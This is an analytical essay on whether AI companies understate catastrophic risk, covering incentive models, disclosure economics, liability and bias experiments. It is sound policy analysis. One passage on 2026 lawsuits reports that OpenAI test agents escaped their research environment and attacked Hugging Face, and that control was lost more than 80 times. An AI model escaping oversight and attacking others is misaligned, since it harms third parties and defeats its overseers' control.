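# The case that AI companies understate catastrophic risk

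## The charge against the companies and what would prove it

A handful of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, train the world's most capable general-purpose AI models. These companies, known in policy discussions as frontier developers, are also the main source of information about how dangerous the models are, because they run most of the tests and decide which results to publish. Several of their leaders have said openly that AI poses a catastrophic risk, meaning a chance that it causes mass death, lasting loss of human control or harm on a comparable scale. Many AI safety advocates nonetheless believe that the companies understate the danger because they have strong reasons to.

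The charge is that AI companies understate catastrophic risk, meaning that they present it as smaller or better controlled than their own evidence supports, whether or not they realise it. Because the charge is about what companies say, its truth doesn't depend on how large the risk is or how the technology turns out.

### The argument from motive

Stripped down, the argument runs like this:

1. Frontier developers profit from building and releasing ever more capable models.
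2. Admitting that the models are gravely dangerous threatens that profit.
3. People and firms shade their judgments toward their interests.
4. So anyone who hears a company's statement about catastrophic risk should correct it upward.

Hardly anyone disputes the first premise. To support the second, advocates usually name four motives. The first is race pressure. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), firms that invest heavily in reducing risk may fall behind firms that put speed first, so a company that found its own models dangerous could fall behind by acting on the finding. The second is valuation. NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) reports that Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it sold shares to the public in November 2026, and news that its next model was too dangerous to sell would hurt its shareholders. The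 third is the more everyday pressure of release schedules, since a worrying test result in the week before a launch obliges somebody to delay a product that the rest of the company is waiting for. The fourth is reluctance to call one's own product unsafe, because doing so invites regulators and lawsuits and is unpleasant for the people who built it.

Ordinary commercial caution may be only a weak check. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that private companies have less incentive to invest in preventing harms that are diffuse, delayed or difficult to trace. Much of the damage from a catastrophe would also fall on people who never bought the product.

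The argument still has a gap between its third line and its fourth. The conclusion follows only if the pressures toward a low estimate outweigh any toward a high one, and some critics hold that companies gain by exaggerating the danger. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, talked about AI's risks to humanity just before ringing the opening bell on the day the shares began trading, which would be odd if every mention of danger lost the company money. Even a sound version of the argument would show only that a stated estimate is too low, so a listener still wouldn't know whether to correct 5% to 6% or to 50%.

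Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks and left Google in 2023 after about a decade there, is the best-known person to make the charge. In *The AI Threat No One Knows How to Stop* (2025), a July episode of the One Decision podcast, he said that many people in big companies are "downplaying the risks publicly". He made an exception of Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, saying that Hassabis understands the risks and "really wants to do something about it". Press reports make the exception look a little sharper than it was. Kumar (2025), in *'The people who control AI are oligarchs'*, put the general accusation before the praise for Hassabis. In the transcript, Hinton first names Hassabis as an example of someone who understands the risks, then says that many others are playing them down.

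Hinton gave no instances, but he did describe a mechanism, drawn from his own case. His boss at Google had invited him to stay, do safety research and say what he liked, and he declined. He left mainly because he was 75 and wanted to retire, and he called the story of the honest scientist who had to quit to tell the truth "a myth". But he thought nobody can take a company's money without being swayed by its interests: "Inevitably, you'll do self censorship." Hinton knew one company well, so his testimony deserves some weight, as does the 2024 "Right to Warn" letter, in which current and former employees of AI companies raised similar worries. His claim is still an opinion about what other people are doing and why.

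### Four things the charge can mean

The charge that AI companies understate catastrophic risk could mean four different things, and evidence for one may be no evidence for another. "Downplaying" suggests that people know the risk is greater than they say, while "self censorship" suggests that they hold back some of what they think. Someone could also understate a risk while believing everything they say, and a company could understate it without any employee toning down what they say.

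The plainest charge is **lying**. Suppose a company's internal tests show that a model gives real help to someone building a biological weapon, and its spokesman says the tests found no such thing. To prove that he lied, an investigator needs to know what he believed at the time, which in practice means internal documents or witnesses. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), forbids a frontier developer to make a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from its models or its management of that risk. The act exempts a statement that was "made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances". A sincere but unreasonable statement is therefore not exempt, but a sincere one that leans only somewhat toward the company's interest would probably be allowed.

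**Selective disclosure** means publishing favourable findings and staying silent on unfavourable ones. A company might run ten tests of a model and publish only the eight that look reassuring, without saying anything false. Proving this would mean comparing the tests it ran with the tests it reported, and outsiders can seldom see the full list of tests run. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) points out that public information rarely shows whether a company "softened or withheld" negative findings. It adds that even when a developer lets outside testers in, the developer can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of their work. The California act helps somewhat by requiring large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments with each new model. They may black out passages to protect trade secrets or security, but they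 must describe and justify the cuts and keep the full text for five years. An investigator with access to the full texts could check at least that part of the record directly. But liability for misleading statements can also encourage selective disclosure, because a company that fears it can say less.

**Motivated reasoning** is sincere judgment pulled toward the conclusion that suits the person judging. For example, a safety team that gets an alarming result shortly before a launch might search hard for flaws in the test, find one, and set the result aside. The team would not have searched if the result had been reassuring. No memo would record a decision to deceive, because nobody made one. The sign of motivated reasoning is this uneven scrutiny, and the cleanest way to detect it is to give similar people the same evidence and vary only what they stand to gain. Inside a company, the nearest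 substitute would be a record of how often staff rerun or discard alarming results compared with reassuring ones.

Some people worry about this before they join these companies. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith listed separate ways the move might corrupt his public views. First, the company might restrict what he could say. He had negotiated terms under which Anthropic must approve writing about his work there, but he may otherwise write freely if he makes clear that he speaks for himself. He still expected informal social pressure. Second, the company might change what he believed, since it could be an echo chamber and people absorb the views around them. Third, his salary and shares might make him less inclined to push for anything that would hurt the business. Only the first worry is about disclosure, since the other two could distort his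 views even if he stated them candidly.

**Selection effects** don't require anyone to change their mind. *Irresponsible Companies Can Be Made of Responsible Employees*, an essay posted online, describes a deliberately crude case in which a company must choose between a 10% chance of destroying the world and the certain loss of a fifth of its market share. In purely financial terms, the end of the world is no worse than bankruptcy, so a 10% chance of losing everything looks better than a sure loss of 20%. Most employees would presumably refuse the gamble if they knew the odds, but nobody does, and people's guesses vary widely around the true figure. If the company ends up hiring people whose guesses are low enough to make the gamble acceptable to them, its whole staff will sincerely support the wrong choice. Nobody has to plan this, because worried people may stay away on their own. In the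 discussion below the essay, a commenter who writes as an OpenAI employee says that many of them do, and calls selective hiring "very real".

To show a selection effect, a researcher would want to know what people believed about the risk when they applied, which of them got offers, which accepted, and who left. The average belief among current staff isn't enough, since a low average could also come from motivated reasoning or from staff knowing something that outsiders don't. Another participant in the same discussion warns that, for the charge as a whole, a determined critic can answer any study that finds no sign of bias by saying the real mechanism is too indirect for the study to detect. If no possible result could count against the charge, it is no longer an empirical claim.

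### Which systems a statement is about

An AI company can discuss the risks of AI in general, of its rivals' systems, or of its own current product, and its incentives differ for each. If a warning about AI in general drives customers away, the whole industry shares the loss. A warning about a rival's system may even bring in customers. Only an admission about its own current product hurts that company in particular, so a company can be entirely frank about AI in general and evasive about what it sells.

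Events at Anthropic in September 2026 show how much these can differ. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI, resigned and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic (the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend), publicly backed him and put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10%. City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* reports that Hubinger also stresses that the risk from current models is low. He fears superintelligence that arises when AI systems help to build ever more capable successors. Anthropic told the newspaper that it had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry".

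Today's models could be fairly safe and their successors lethal, so none of this is contradictory. Hubinger's candour about the future is therefore weak evidence about the accuracy of Anthropic's claims for its present safeguards, and anyone who wants to test those claims has to look at the safeguards. Hubinger's statement that Anthropic has no plan yet for keeping superintelligence under human control is harder to classify, because the company may build such a system itself. The statement is about both AI in general and a possible future product. Advocates press this point in a statement quoted in Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), objecting that Anthropic warns of self-improving AI "yet races to build it first". They think the company's conduct does not support its reputation for safety, but they can hardly be accusing it of hiding the general danger.

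### Measuring a bias when nobody knows the true risk

One can check a weather forecaster for bias by counting how often it rains on the days given a 30% chance, but no one can check a company's estimate of extinction risk this way. Human extinction has never happened, and no one would be left to check the estimate if it did. Anyone who wants to show that a company understates the risk therefore has to infer it from other comparisons, and every kind of comparison has a weakness.

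One way to test the charge is to compare what the same speaker says at different times or to different audiences. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superintelligent AI would probably kill everyone, do this in *Isn't this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders*, an online companion to their book. In 2015 Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". They write that when he addressed Congress in 2023, he left that threat out and listed concerns such as privacy, disinformation and economic effects. The contrast is some evidence of understatement, but the statements were eight years apart, and Altman's audience, his job and the technology had all changed. A cleaner comparison would hold the date fixed and vary only the audience.

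The companies' defenders can use the same method. In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) tries to refute the rival charge that the companies exaggerate the risk. He cites a 62-page record of an October 2013 discussion in which Amodei was already debating the dangers of superintelligence, years before he had a company to promote. That is good evidence that Amodei did not invent the worry to sell a product. It has much less bearing on whether he understates risk, because someone who has worried since 2013 can still play down the dangers of his newest model.

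Comparing insiders with outsiders is also difficult, for a different reason: the groups differ in more than their interests. Insiders know unpublished facts, and they chose to work at the companies. If they give lower estimates of risk, the cause could be money, selection or better information. Alexander argues that experts with no tie to the big companies are just as concerned as insiders, and takes this as proof that companies are not inflating the danger. Equal estimates would also count against a large downward bias, at least in opinions about AI in general, but they would not rule out a smaller one offset by an opposite influence.

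The most promising test is to compare what a company first says about a particular model with what later comes to light. This replaces an unanswerable question about the fate of humanity with a narrower one, such as whether a model that its maker called incapable of a serious cyberattack turned out to be capable of one. A single error proves little, since testing is hard and honest people make mistakes. But honest errors should sometimes overstate the danger and sometimes understate it, so a run of corrections that nearly all make the product look more dangerous would be hard to explain by chance. Even then, the count may mislead, because outside researchers have more reason to look for dangers a company missed than for dangers it overrated.

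### Turning the argument on the advocates

Safety advocates have interests too. Some run organisations that live on donations, some have books to sell, and many have staked their reputations on the danger being large. With a few words changed, the four-line argument above would lead to the conclusion that advocates' estimates need correcting downward. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes how easily a motive can be fitted to either story, with commentators widely taking Hubinger's statement either as a public-relations disaster or as calculated fear marketing, weeks before a share sale that could value Anthropic at $2 trillion.

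The backlash against Coxon and his supporters relied heavily on this sort of reasoning. Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, collected more than 10,000 posts on X and found dozens of accounts making such attacks, including the claim that people who warn about AI are running a paid influence campaign. Many of the accounts had ties to the AI industry, to political groups it funds or to the White House, although some had no known ties. Johnston concedes that many groups warning about AI are well funded and that any powerful interest group deserves scepticism, but he replies that the accusation applies equally to the people making it. That seems right, but it means that both sides have interests at stake, and there is no reason to suppose that their biases cancel out.

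Yudkowsky and Soares say that the companies "routinely downplay this issue", but they also argue, sensibly, that we can learn a little from an executive's motives about how far to trust the executive, and hardly anything about whether the danger is real. By the same reasoning, it would be wrong to dismiss advocates' case because they make a living from it. It would also be wrong to dismiss a company's report of low risk because of the company's motives, if the company can show its evidence.

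## Why a company might understate risk: models of races, selection and disclosure

A company's motives can suggest where inaccurate safety reports are likely, though they can't establish whether a particular report is accurate. Economists and AI researchers have developed several simple models of how a company might come to understate a risk. The models differ on who is at fault, and in one of them no one is. The strength of most of the pressures they describe depends on how much a frightening finding would cost the company, so this section starts with the money at stake.

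### The money at stake in late 2026

Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. According to ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026), the company offered 980 million shares at $83 each, raising $81.3 billion. The shares closed that day at $97.17, which valued the company at about $1.75 trillion. *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation* (Bhuiyan, 2026) gives a lower figure for the same close, probably because it is based on a different share count. At the higher valuation, a scare that cut the share price by 1% would cost shareholders about $17.5 billion.

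Founders and staff hold a good part of this. Inquisitr's *Anthropic IPO raises record $81 billion at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026) reports that the seven co-founders plan to give away 80% of their equity, a pledge worth $112 billion at the offering price. That would leave them about $28 billion, or $4 billion each on average. A new charitable fund, staff pledges and company matches could together provide $156 billion for philanthropy. The pledges weaken the most basic motive, personal enrichment, but a founder who plans to give away $16 billion, the average pledge, still has a reason to protect the value of the shares.

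Outside shareholders can do little to change Anthropic's decisions. According to its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company owned by the co-founders holds 50.1% of the vote on most matters, and a trust with financially disinterested trustees chooses most of the board. Investors who disliked a frank warning about risk could sell their shares but could not vote out the management.

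Anthropic has less control over its bills. *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (EconoTimes, 2026) describes purchase and lease obligations of $900.9 billion, mostly for computing. Of this, $70.7 billion falls due in the twelve months after September 2026, or about $1.4 billion a week. Amodei has said that the company must order capacity years before it knows how much revenue that capacity will bring, and that it plans around a pessimistic growth scenario so that it can still pay. Some of the agreements may require payment for capacity it never uses. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) puts the minimum owed to Google, Amazon and Microsoft on such terms at $276.2 billion. Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that Anthropic's customers, by contrast, can leave whenever they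 like. A safety finding that delayed a new model by two months would therefore hurt the company financially, even if nobody who worked there owned shares.

OpenAI is under more financial pressure. Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI Is Hitting Serious Financial Trouble*, cites a *Financial Times* report that the company made an operating loss of $13.5 billion in its latest quarter and has struggled to close a $20 billion funding round, having first hoped for $30 billion. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Struggles to Close $20 Billion Funding Round as Investors Balk*, reports that the round values OpenAI at $1.25 trillion and that investors had committed about $11 billion. In November, 24/7 Wall St.'s *OpenAI Raises $15 Billion at a $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026) cited a CNBC figure of $15 billion instead. Faisal also reports that OpenAI has postponed its own IPO to the first half of 2027. If financial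 pressure distorts safety statements, one would expect more distortion from a company still asking investors for cash than from one that has just taken in $81 billion.

But that is a guess about how strong the pressure is. The sums don't show its direction, or whether it affects what a company does, what its people believe or what it publishes.

### Racing and cutting corners

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), by researchers linked to Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, presents the best-known model of race pressure. In the model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, *c*, set by chance between 0 and a maximum, μ, and then chooses a safety level, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete precautions). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. The winner's AI then causes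 a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

A team's choice depends on how much it minds losing. It values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's safe victory at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. If *e* is 1, the team considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster, and if *e* is 0, it doesn't care who wins as long as the AI is safe.

Take the case where no team knows anybody's capability, even its own. Taking slightly less care raises a team's chance of winning and lowers the value of winning. In equilibrium, where no team can do better by changing its choice alone, these effects balance and every team picks

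*s* = μ / (*n* × *e*),

or 1 if that is smaller, where *n* is the number of teams. With μ and *e* both equal to 1, two teams each choose a safety level of one half, and the chance of disaster is 50%. Five teams each choose one fifth, and the chance is 80%. A larger μ makes the race safer, because differences in skill then decide more races and a small cut in precautions decides fewer.

Information changes the result. Solving the model with μ = 1 gives these chances of disaster:

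| | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, *e* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 teams, *e* = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 teams, *e* = ½ | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 teams, *e* = ½ | 60% | 72% | 67% |

A team that knows it is weak can stay competitive only by taking less care, and a stronger team that expects this has less room to be careful. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman summed up the pattern as more knowledge, more danger, but the lower half of the table shows a partial exception. Once teams know their own strength, seeing their rivals' strength as well makes the race somewhat safer, because a leader who can see that it is far ahead can slow down. Still, in every row the race is safest when no team knows any team's strength, including its own. Real developers are far from that condition, since they publish benchmark scores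 with nearly every release.

The percentages depend on the assumptions that a winner with no precautions always causes a disaster and that each team chooses a single level of safety once, so they are not forecasts. The model is also favorable to the companies in one respect, in that each team loses everything it stood to gain if there is a disaster, and the harm to the rest of humanity isn't counted.

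The model predicts carelessness. It includes no public statements, and each team knows exactly how much danger it is accepting. Direct evidence for the model would therefore be conduct, such as a developer loosening its safety framework (its published rules on which dangerous capabilities trigger which safeguards) when a rival pulls ahead, even if the developer is completely open about doing so.

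The race model can explain false reassurance as well as carelessness if we add an outsider with the power to slow a team down, such as a regulator who can block a release or a large customer who can cancel a contract. If the outsider could observe *s*, the team would gain nothing by lying about it. If the outsider has to rely on what the team says, a team that has cut its precautions gains by overstating them. The gain depends on the outsider's power. Where nobody can stop a developer, it loses little by admitting that it is racing, and may even excuse the race on the grounds that someone worse would otherwise get there first. Anthropic's critics accuse it of something close to this when they complain that it warns of self-improving AI while racing to build it. With the outsider included, the race model predicts that companies will understate risk more to people who can delay a product than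 to people who can't, such as a podcast audience.

### Selection without dishonesty

The race model assumes that everyone knows the odds. In fact people's estimates differ enormously, and this alone can slant what the public hears.

Suppose a project's true chance of ending in catastrophe is 10%, and five developers estimate that chance independently. Their estimates are honest and, on average, neither too high nor too low, but they vary. The variation is easier to measure in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds, because a probability near zero has little room to fall, while its log-odds can move equally far in either direction. A 10% chance means odds of 1 to 9, or log-odds of −2.20. If the estimates have a standard deviation of 1 on that scale, a typical error turns 10% into 4% or 23%.

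On average, the lowest of five draws from a normal distribution lies 1.16 standard deviations below the mean, and the highest lies equally far above it. The expected lowest estimate is then −3.36 in log-odds, or about 3.4%, and the expected highest is −1.03, or about 26%.

Suppose the most optimistic of the five builds the system, while the most worried gives up and becomes a campaigner. The public then hears from a builder who puts the risk at a third of its true value and a critic who puts it at more than two and a half times its true value. Both are sincere, and money has influenced neither. Averaging their log-odds would recover the true risk here, but only because the example makes their errors the same size. In practice, the two groups may not be equally extreme or equally vocal.

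In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) studied the general problem, which arises in any group whose members can each take an irreversible step alone. In one example, a team of scientists has accidentally created an airborne form of HIV. Most of them think publication is too risky, but one disagrees and mentions the discovery at a conference, after which the others can no longer keep it secret. Because a single optimist is enough, the group acts more often than its members' combined judgment would warrant, and the tendency worsens as the group grows.

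With the same numbers, the chance that someone proceeds rises quickly with the number of developers. Suppose building is justified only if the risk is under 5%, and the true risk is 10%, so nobody should proceed. A lone developer has about a 23% chance of underestimating the risk badly enough to proceed. With five developers, the chance that at least one proceeds is about 72%. Those who proceed would typically estimate the risk at around 3%.

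Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg recommend that each member of such a group give some weight to what the others would decide. A developer that is willing to build when equally well-informed people are not should suspect that its own estimate of the risk is among the lower ones. This is good advice but hard for a company to follow, because people who decide not to build usually don't announce it.

The example's result is sensitive to its assumptions. If developers read the same papers and share the same errors, their estimates vary less. With half the standard deviation, the lowest of five estimates is just under 6%. A more serious problem is that the example assumes people join AI companies because they are optimistic, when some join because they are frightened. Amodei was debating the dangers of superintelligence in 2013, and someone who thought those dangers negligible would have little reason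 to take a job on a safety team. Selection could therefore push a safety team's estimates above the public's and a sales department's below. A model can't establish which effect is larger for a whole company, because that depends on who actually joins and leaves.

### When silence works

Selection affects what people believe, while disclosure theory, a branch of economics, takes beliefs as given and models what a firm will choose to publish. Its founding result is surprisingly favourable to companies, or at least to the audience's chances of learning the truth.

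Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981) and Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) reached the same result independently. Suppose a firm knows the quality of its product, which is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100. The firm can prove the quality at no cost or stay silent, but it can't publish a false figure. Buyers value a silent firm's product at what they expect it to be worth.

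If firms' product quality were spread evenly from 0 to 100 and none disclosed it, buyers would assume the average, 50. Any firm with a better product would then disclose. Only firms below 50 would still be silent, so buyers would lower their estimate for silent firms to 25, and firms between 25 and 50 would disclose too. This would continue until only the worst firm had nothing to gain by disclosing, and buyers would take silence to mean the worst possible quality. In such a market, a developer that published nothing about whether its model could help to make a biological weapon would fare as badly as one that published a failed test.

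This depends on buyers being sure that the firm has the information. *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985) drops that assumption. Suppose there is an 80% chance that the firm knows its quality, and outsiders can't tell whether it does. A silent firm might be hiding a poor result, or it might have nothing to report. Buyers therefore can't assume the worst about silent firms, so a firm with poor results can benefit from staying silent.

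The cut-off is easy to find. Call it *t*: informed firms above *t* disclose and informed firms below it don't. Silent firms are then a mixture of uninformed ones, worth 50 on average, and hiding ones, worth *t*/2 on average. A firm exactly at the cut-off must be indifferent between disclosing and staying silent, so the average value of a silent firm has to equal *t*:

*t* = [0.2 × 50 + 0.8 × (*t*/100) × (*t*/2)] ÷ [0.2 + 0.8 × (*t*/100)].

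This reduces to *t*² + 50*t* − 2,500 = 0, which gives *t* ≈ 31. Firms that know their quality is below 31 keep quiet. About 45% of all firms are silent, and more than half of those are hiding bad news. Buyers value every silent firm at 31, which overvalues the firms hiding bad news, worth about 15 on average, and undervalues the honest firms that don't know their quality, worth 50 on average. Even if outsiders are 95% sure that a firm has tested, firms that know their quality is below about 18 still keep quiet.

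Frontier developers are closer to Dye's case than to Grossman's and Milgrom's. A developer publishes a system card with each major model, describing the model's tests, abilities and hazards, but outsiders rarely see the full list of tests behind it. If a card gives no result for a dangerous ability, the result may have been bad, or the developer may not have tested for it.

Selective disclosure does not necessarily give the public too rosy a picture. Buyers in Dye's model know that some silent firms are hiding something, and they discount silence by exactly the right amount, so they are not fooled on average. Readers who look only at what firms have published will overestimate quality, because disclosed qualities run from 31 to 100 and average about 65, while the true average is 50. A rival's analysts will probably correct for this, but a journalist summarising ten system cards on a deadline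 may not. For that kind of reader, selective disclosure understates risk even when every published statement is true.

The model also suggests that the problem could be fixed by letting outsiders see that a test took place. Medical journals do something similar by refusing to publish clinical trials that researchers failed to register in advance. If AI developers had to list their planned safety tests before running them, outsiders would notice a missing result, and the unravelling that Grossman and Milgrom described could begin again.

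### When it pays not to know

In Dye's model, chance determines whether a firm learns its quality. Suppose instead that a firm can choose whether to run a test, and that buyers assume an 80% chance that it did, whatever it chose. A firm that tests can publish a good result and withhold a bad one, and buyers will value it at about 55 on average. A firm that never tests has nothing to publish, and buyers will value it at 31. Companies that are allowed to withhold results therefore have a strong incentive to test.

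Compulsory disclosure removes this reason to test. If a law obliges firms to publish whatever they find, buyers can infer from a firm's silence that it hasn't tested, and they credit it with the average, which is 50 in this example. Testing would also bring 50 on average, so paying for a test would lose the firm money on average. *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2012) analyses the resulting trade-off. Forcing firms to publish what they already know helps consumers, but firms that can't hide bad results test less, and the loss can outweigh the gain. The argument is weaker for companies that also test to find and fix faults, as AI developers certainly do.

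Liability can have a similar effect, depending on the rule. *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk* (Shavell, 1992) compares the possible rules. For example, a model might have a 10% chance of containing a flaw that would do $1 billion of harm but would cost $200 million to fix once found. Under strict liability, the company pays for the harm whether or not it was at fault, so without a test it faces an expected bill of $100 million. With a test, it expects to spend $20 million on repairs, so it should be willing to pay up to $80 million for the test.

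Under a negligence rule, the company pays only if it behaved unreasonably. If the court considers only whether the company behaved reasonably given what it knew, not testing is cheaper, because a company that never tested owes nothing, while a company that tests takes on an expected $20 million in repairs. Courts can remove this advantage by asking whether the company should have tested, but a judge must then decide which tests a competent developer would have run on a technology that changes every few months.

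Strict liability also falls short for catastrophes, because a company can lose no more than it owns. A developer worth $1.75 trillion whose AI did $10 trillion of damage could pay for less than a fifth of it, and after anything near extinction, no court would be left to enforce a judgment. Insurance might not cover the rest either. Anthropic tells investors that a catastrophic AI incident might exceed what the whole insurance industry could cover.

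Lawsuits in late 2026 show that a company's liability may depend heavily on what it knew. In July, hundreds of AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped its research environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, for about two and a half days. A public-interest law group later filed a suit that rests on the claim that OpenAI knew its agents were out of control and failed to rein them in, according to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*. California then sued on 16 November. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it ran such tests under strict control and constant oversight, while ignoring or missing signs that its agents had already escaped. It also accuses the company of refusing to give investigators details of all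 the incidents it knows about. No court has ruled on these claims. OpenAI points to strengthened safeguards and to the reports it has published, according to Bot Mutiny's *California Sues OpenAI Over Agent Cybersecurity Incidents* (2026).

If California proves its claim about the assurances, it will have shown a clear case of understatement, because the assurances concerned OpenAI's own systems and contradicted what the company had reason to know. The direct penalty looks modest. EconoTimes' *California Seeks Injunction Over Alleged OpenAI Agent Breaches* (2026) puts it at $2,500 for each proven violation, so the total would depend on how a court counts violations. A court order restricting OpenAI's testing could cost the company far more.

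The California Attorney General states that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI could give that figure only because it had noticed and counted the incidents. A developer with worse monitoring would have had fewer incidents to admit and less legal trouble as a result. Unless courts and regulators treat poor record-keeping as an offence in itself, they may encourage companies to keep fewer records.

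A company's frank warnings can also be used against it in court. On 12 November four nonprofit groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and two SpaceX companies. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) builds much of its case from the defendants' own warnings, including Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly". "Unfortunately, Defendants are not wrong," the nonprofits add. They want the court to stop the companies from developing or deploying more capable systems, as EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026) reports. Within a week of this suit, California sued a developer over its reassurances. A cautious company lawyer who read both complaints would probably advise saying less about risk, whether to warn or to reassure.

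### Reasons to be candid

Some commercial pressure encourages disclosure, but customers enforce honesty about common failures much better than about rare and terrible ones. A bank that gives an AI agent access to its accounts wants to know how often the agent deletes things it shouldn't, and will soon find out if the developer has lied. Anthropic's customers can leave at any time, so hiding an everyday fault would be foolish. But this pressure works only when customers notice the fault, and if a model gives dangerous help to one would-be poisoner in ten million users, the bank will never see it.

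Concern for its reputation can also deter a company from hiding bad results. A developer that expects to publish system cards for years loses the value of all the later ones if people stop believing them. Suppose hiding a bad result saves $1 billion and exposure would cost $5 billion in lost trust. Hiding it pays only if the chance of exposure is below one in five. Outside testers, departing employees and hackers all raise that chance. But a company short of cash may care less about trust in 2030 than about its funding round this month. This is another reason to think that the pressure to understate risk varies between companies and over time.

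Investors get legal protection that the public mostly lacks. A company selling shares in the United States must list its risk factors and is liable for leaving out anything important. Buyers of newly issued shares can sue over a misleading registration document without proving that anyone meant to mislead them. This gives lawyers a reason to include every danger they can think of, at least in that document. Anthropic has already gone through this process, and OpenAI will have to if it floats in 2027. But the law protects investors against losses on their shares, and doesn't require a company to tell anyone how likely a catastrophe is. Even a complete list of possible dangers can leave readers with no idea which ones matter.

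Some incentives even favour exaggerating risk. In *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983), Salop and Scheffman showed that a firm can profit from something that raises its own costs, provided it hurts competitors more. Suppose new safety rules would cost each developer $50 million a year. That is about six hours of Anthropic's computing bills for next year, but it may be a start-up's whole budget. A large developer could therefore gain by frightening legislators, though only into passing rules it can comfortably meet. The ban that the nonprofits want would hurt all the big developers.

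Danger can also work as advertising. "Our model can break into almost any company's network" is both a warning and a sales pitch. But few customers want a product that its maker can't control, so the most profitable message is that the model is extraordinarily powerful and that the safeguards hold. A company that followed this incentive would be frank about what its model can do. If it exaggerated anything, it would be how well it can control the model.

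### What the models predict together

Together, these pressures would lead companies to understate some risks more than others, rather than play down all danger as the simple argument from motive predicts. Companies would be fairly frank about the risks of AI in general, because such talk does an individual company little harm, may bring helpful regulation and advertises the technology. They would understate risk mainly in claims about their own safeguards, especially those against rare disasters that customers never encounter, and would do so more when a launch or a funding round is close.

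These models also predict that companies will understate risk more often by omission than by lying. The omissions would include tests that a company ran but didn't report, tests it chose not to run, and incidents nobody logged. Lies should be rare wherever a false statement carries a penalty. If companies published many alarming results, that would be evidence against this account, but only if outsiders could see that the unpublished results were no worse.

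Low estimates from people inside the companies would be much weaker evidence, because selection alone can produce an estimate of 3% when the risk is 10%. A different pattern of hiring could produce an estimate that is too high.

The models give almost no indication of whether the typical safeguard claim is slightly or wildly overconfident. Their percentages depend on assumptions about enmity, scatter and doubt that were chosen for convenience, and nobody has measured any of the three at an AI company.

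## Experiments on self-interested judgment and records from other industries

Experiments can show whether a stake in the outcome changes what people sincerely believe, which economic models can't do. Drug companies and Exxon offer another kind of evidence, because they studied the effects of their own products for decades and left records that outsiders could check.

### Reading a file from one side

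In *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining*, Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues (1995) had pairs of people bargain over a lawsuit, with one playing a motorcyclist suing for $100,000 and the other playing the car driver being sued. Both received the same 27 pages of testimony from a real Texas case, and each knew the other had them too. Before bargaining, each guessed how much a Texas judge who read the same file had awarded, and earned a bonus for coming within $5,000. They then had 30 minutes to settle, and legal fees rose every five minutes. If they didn't settle, the judge's award of $30,560 applied.

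Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997) report in *Creating Convergence* that the plaintiffs' guesses in this series of experiments averaged almost twice the defendants'. Bluffing is an unlikely explanation, since only an accurate guess earned the bonus.

The 1995 experiment also varied when people learned which side they were on. Some learned it before reading the case file, and others only after they had read it and made their guesses, just before bargaining. Pairs who knew their sides from the start settled less often, even though both groups had the same information and interests by the time bargaining began. Autor (2006), in lecture slides titled *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias*, adds that the order no longer seemed to matter once the analysis allowed for differences in how the two sides saw the case. The bias apparently arises while people read the file. AI company employees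 may be prone to the same bias, because they already know which side they are on when they read nearly every test result.

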